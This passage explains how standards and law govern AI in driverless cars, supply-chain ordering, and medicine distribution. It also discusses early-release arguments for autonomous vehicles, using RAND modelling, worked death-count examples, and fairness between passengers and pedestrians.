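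ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a car detects a flood, slows down and drives into it anyway. Developers test the hazardous situations they know about and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The search matters most for driverless cars, but a list of discovered hazards doesn't show how many remain. Finding 20 new kinds of hazard in the last 10,000 hours of testing would show that the search is unfinished, but finding none could mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the tests have become repetitive.

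ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components themselves, including how developers select training data and test the trained model. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can later become a full standard. Two companies could follow all three documents and still choose different levels of acceptable risk. US federal law requires none of the three, so their influence there depends on insurers, courts and the companies' customers.

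### Supply chains: whether any approval regime applies

No regulator approves the networks that order shampoo or phone cases. The main external constraint is the contract between a supplier and its customer, which often sets a service level and a penalty for missing it. Different ways of measuring service level give very different numbers. The seller in the newsvendor example who orders 126 papers has enough on 90% of days, but about 99% of customers get a paper because the seller is usually only a few short on the other days. If a contract specifies only "95% service", the same network could therefore meet or miss the target, depending on the measure. When mean demand jumps to 150, the first figure falls to 11% and the second to 83%.

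Contracts also tend to protect customers least in the conditions that cause distribution shift. Many excuse a supplier during a pandemic, war or natural disaster, when a hospital may depend most on its deliveries. A penalty compensates the customer for lost sales but not the patient who went without a medicine, because the patient isn't a party to the contract.

Medicines have stricter rules. A wholesaler in the EU needs an authorisation, must ensure appropriate and continued supplies within the limits of its responsibilities, and can lose the authorisation if it breaks the rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Good Distribution Practice* (2013), wholesalers should also show that a computerised system produces the desired results accurately and consistently before they use it. An inspector could reasonably ask for such evidence about a neural network that orders insulin. The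 guidelines mostly cover storage, traceability and falsified medicines, and set no limit on forecast error. American law also requires distributors to hold licences and trace packages, and manufacturers to warn the FDA about certain interruptions in production.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if a blood bank uses it to identify ineligible donors or to stop the release of unsuitable units. A neural network that only forecasts how many platelets a hospital will need probably isn't a device, even though a bad forecast could leave a bleeding patient without platelets.

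The EU AI Act's critical infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not the supply of food, medicines or blood. Even in the sectors it covers, it includes only AI intended as a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), draft European Commission guidelines would also limit the category to AI used by government-designated critical organisations, and would exclude systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs.

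Even in a sector that the Act covers, it can be hard to tell whether a forecasting system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists forecasting electricity demand as not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also lists predicting grid imbalances as not high-risk because the link to harm isn't direct, though it accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability. The Omnibus may complicate this, because its definition of a safety component excludes systems used only for efficiency or convenience but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, before the final text of the Omnibus, so it may have to reconsider some of its examples.

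Nearly all neural networks that order stock for supply chains can be used without regulatory approval, though some of the companies that use them need a licence. A medicine distributor can lose its licence over its computer systems, but no authority has to examine the network before it starts ordering.

### How safe is safe enough

Regulators also disagree with companies, and with each other, about how well a system must perform before its release. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled hundreds of possible futures to compare releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, early release saved more lives in every future, and in many of them it saved more than half a million. This is because human drivers continue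 to cause deaths during the wait, and the cars improve faster with experience on the road.

The size of the benefit depends on how early release affects later progress. Suppose there are 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 400 deaths a year, and cars that are 80% safer would prevent 3,200. The table compares six years under different assumptions.

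| Policy | When the better version arrives | Deaths prevented in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better version | Start of year 6 | 3,200 |
| Release early | Start of year 6 | 5,200 |
| Release early, and experience speeds up progress | Start of year 5 | 8,000 |
| Release early, and a backlash delays progress | Start of year 7 | 2,400 |

A one-year delay is enough to reverse the result. Such a backlash happened to Cruise, whose robotaxi business never recovered from one crash and the way its staff disclosed it. Waymo's growth suggests that careful early release can speed up progress instead.

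Critics of early release point out that nobody could verify a 10% improvement in the death rate in advance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles of driving, and the same method gives about 50 billion for 10%. Supporters can reply that injury crashes provide evidence much sooner, and that a company can start with a small fleet and expand it as the evidence accumulates. The difficulty of proving a 10% improvement hardly matters for Waymo's cars, because their 82% reduction in injury crashes is so large, but it is a serious problem for a newcomer with a few hundred thousand miles.

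A low average failure rate doesn't excuse a particular mistake. A driver with 30 years of safe driving still has to stop for a school bus, and a court wouldn't excuse the driver for injuring a child because of those years. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the definition of safety for such cars has to include legal and ethical constraints. The case for stricter conditions is strongest for avoidable failures, because a company that knows about a fault can often fix it or keep its cars away from the places where it occurs.

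But by Waymo's figures, withdrawing the whole fleet would add about three injury crashes for every million miles that shifted to average human drivers. A narrow restriction, such as keeping the cars off freeways or away from schools at certain hours, deals with the fault and keeps most of the safety benefit.

A rule that considers only total deaths could allow a car that makes some road users less safe. Suppose that out of every 100 people killed on the roads, 82 are in vehicles and 18 are on foot. A car that reduced deaths in vehicles by 40% but increased pedestrian deaths by half would lower the total from 100 to about 76. Passengers would be safer, but pedestrians would be in more danger, and many of them would never ride in such a car. Someone who cares only about the total can reply that banning the car would let 24 more people die. A regulator could instead require that no major group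 be worse off than before, which would rule out this car but allow one that reduced deaths in vehicles without increasing pedestrian deaths.

Diagnosis raises the same issues, but the alternatives are different. A mediocre retinal-screening network that helps a district with no eye doctor could make care worse in a city with plenty of specialists. A network can also help most patients and still miss more disease in one group. For most supply chains, waiting costs only money, and a company can decide for itself whether to wait.

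Some of these disagreements are about facts. Data can show how quickly systems improve with use, whether early failures delay later progress, which groups benefit, and what people would use if the system weren't available. For example, crash records broken down by victim would show whether a real fleet resembles the one that endangers pedestrians.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. People differ on whether a death from a known software fault is worse than a death caused by a drunk driver, and on whether a gain for many can justify a greater risk for a few who didn't agree to it. Disagreements about the burden of proof are partly about data and partly about values. A regulator can use statistics to estimate that a system has an 80% chance of being safer than people, but whether 80% is enough depends on how the regulator weighs the deaths from releasing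 a dangerous system against those from holding back a safe one.
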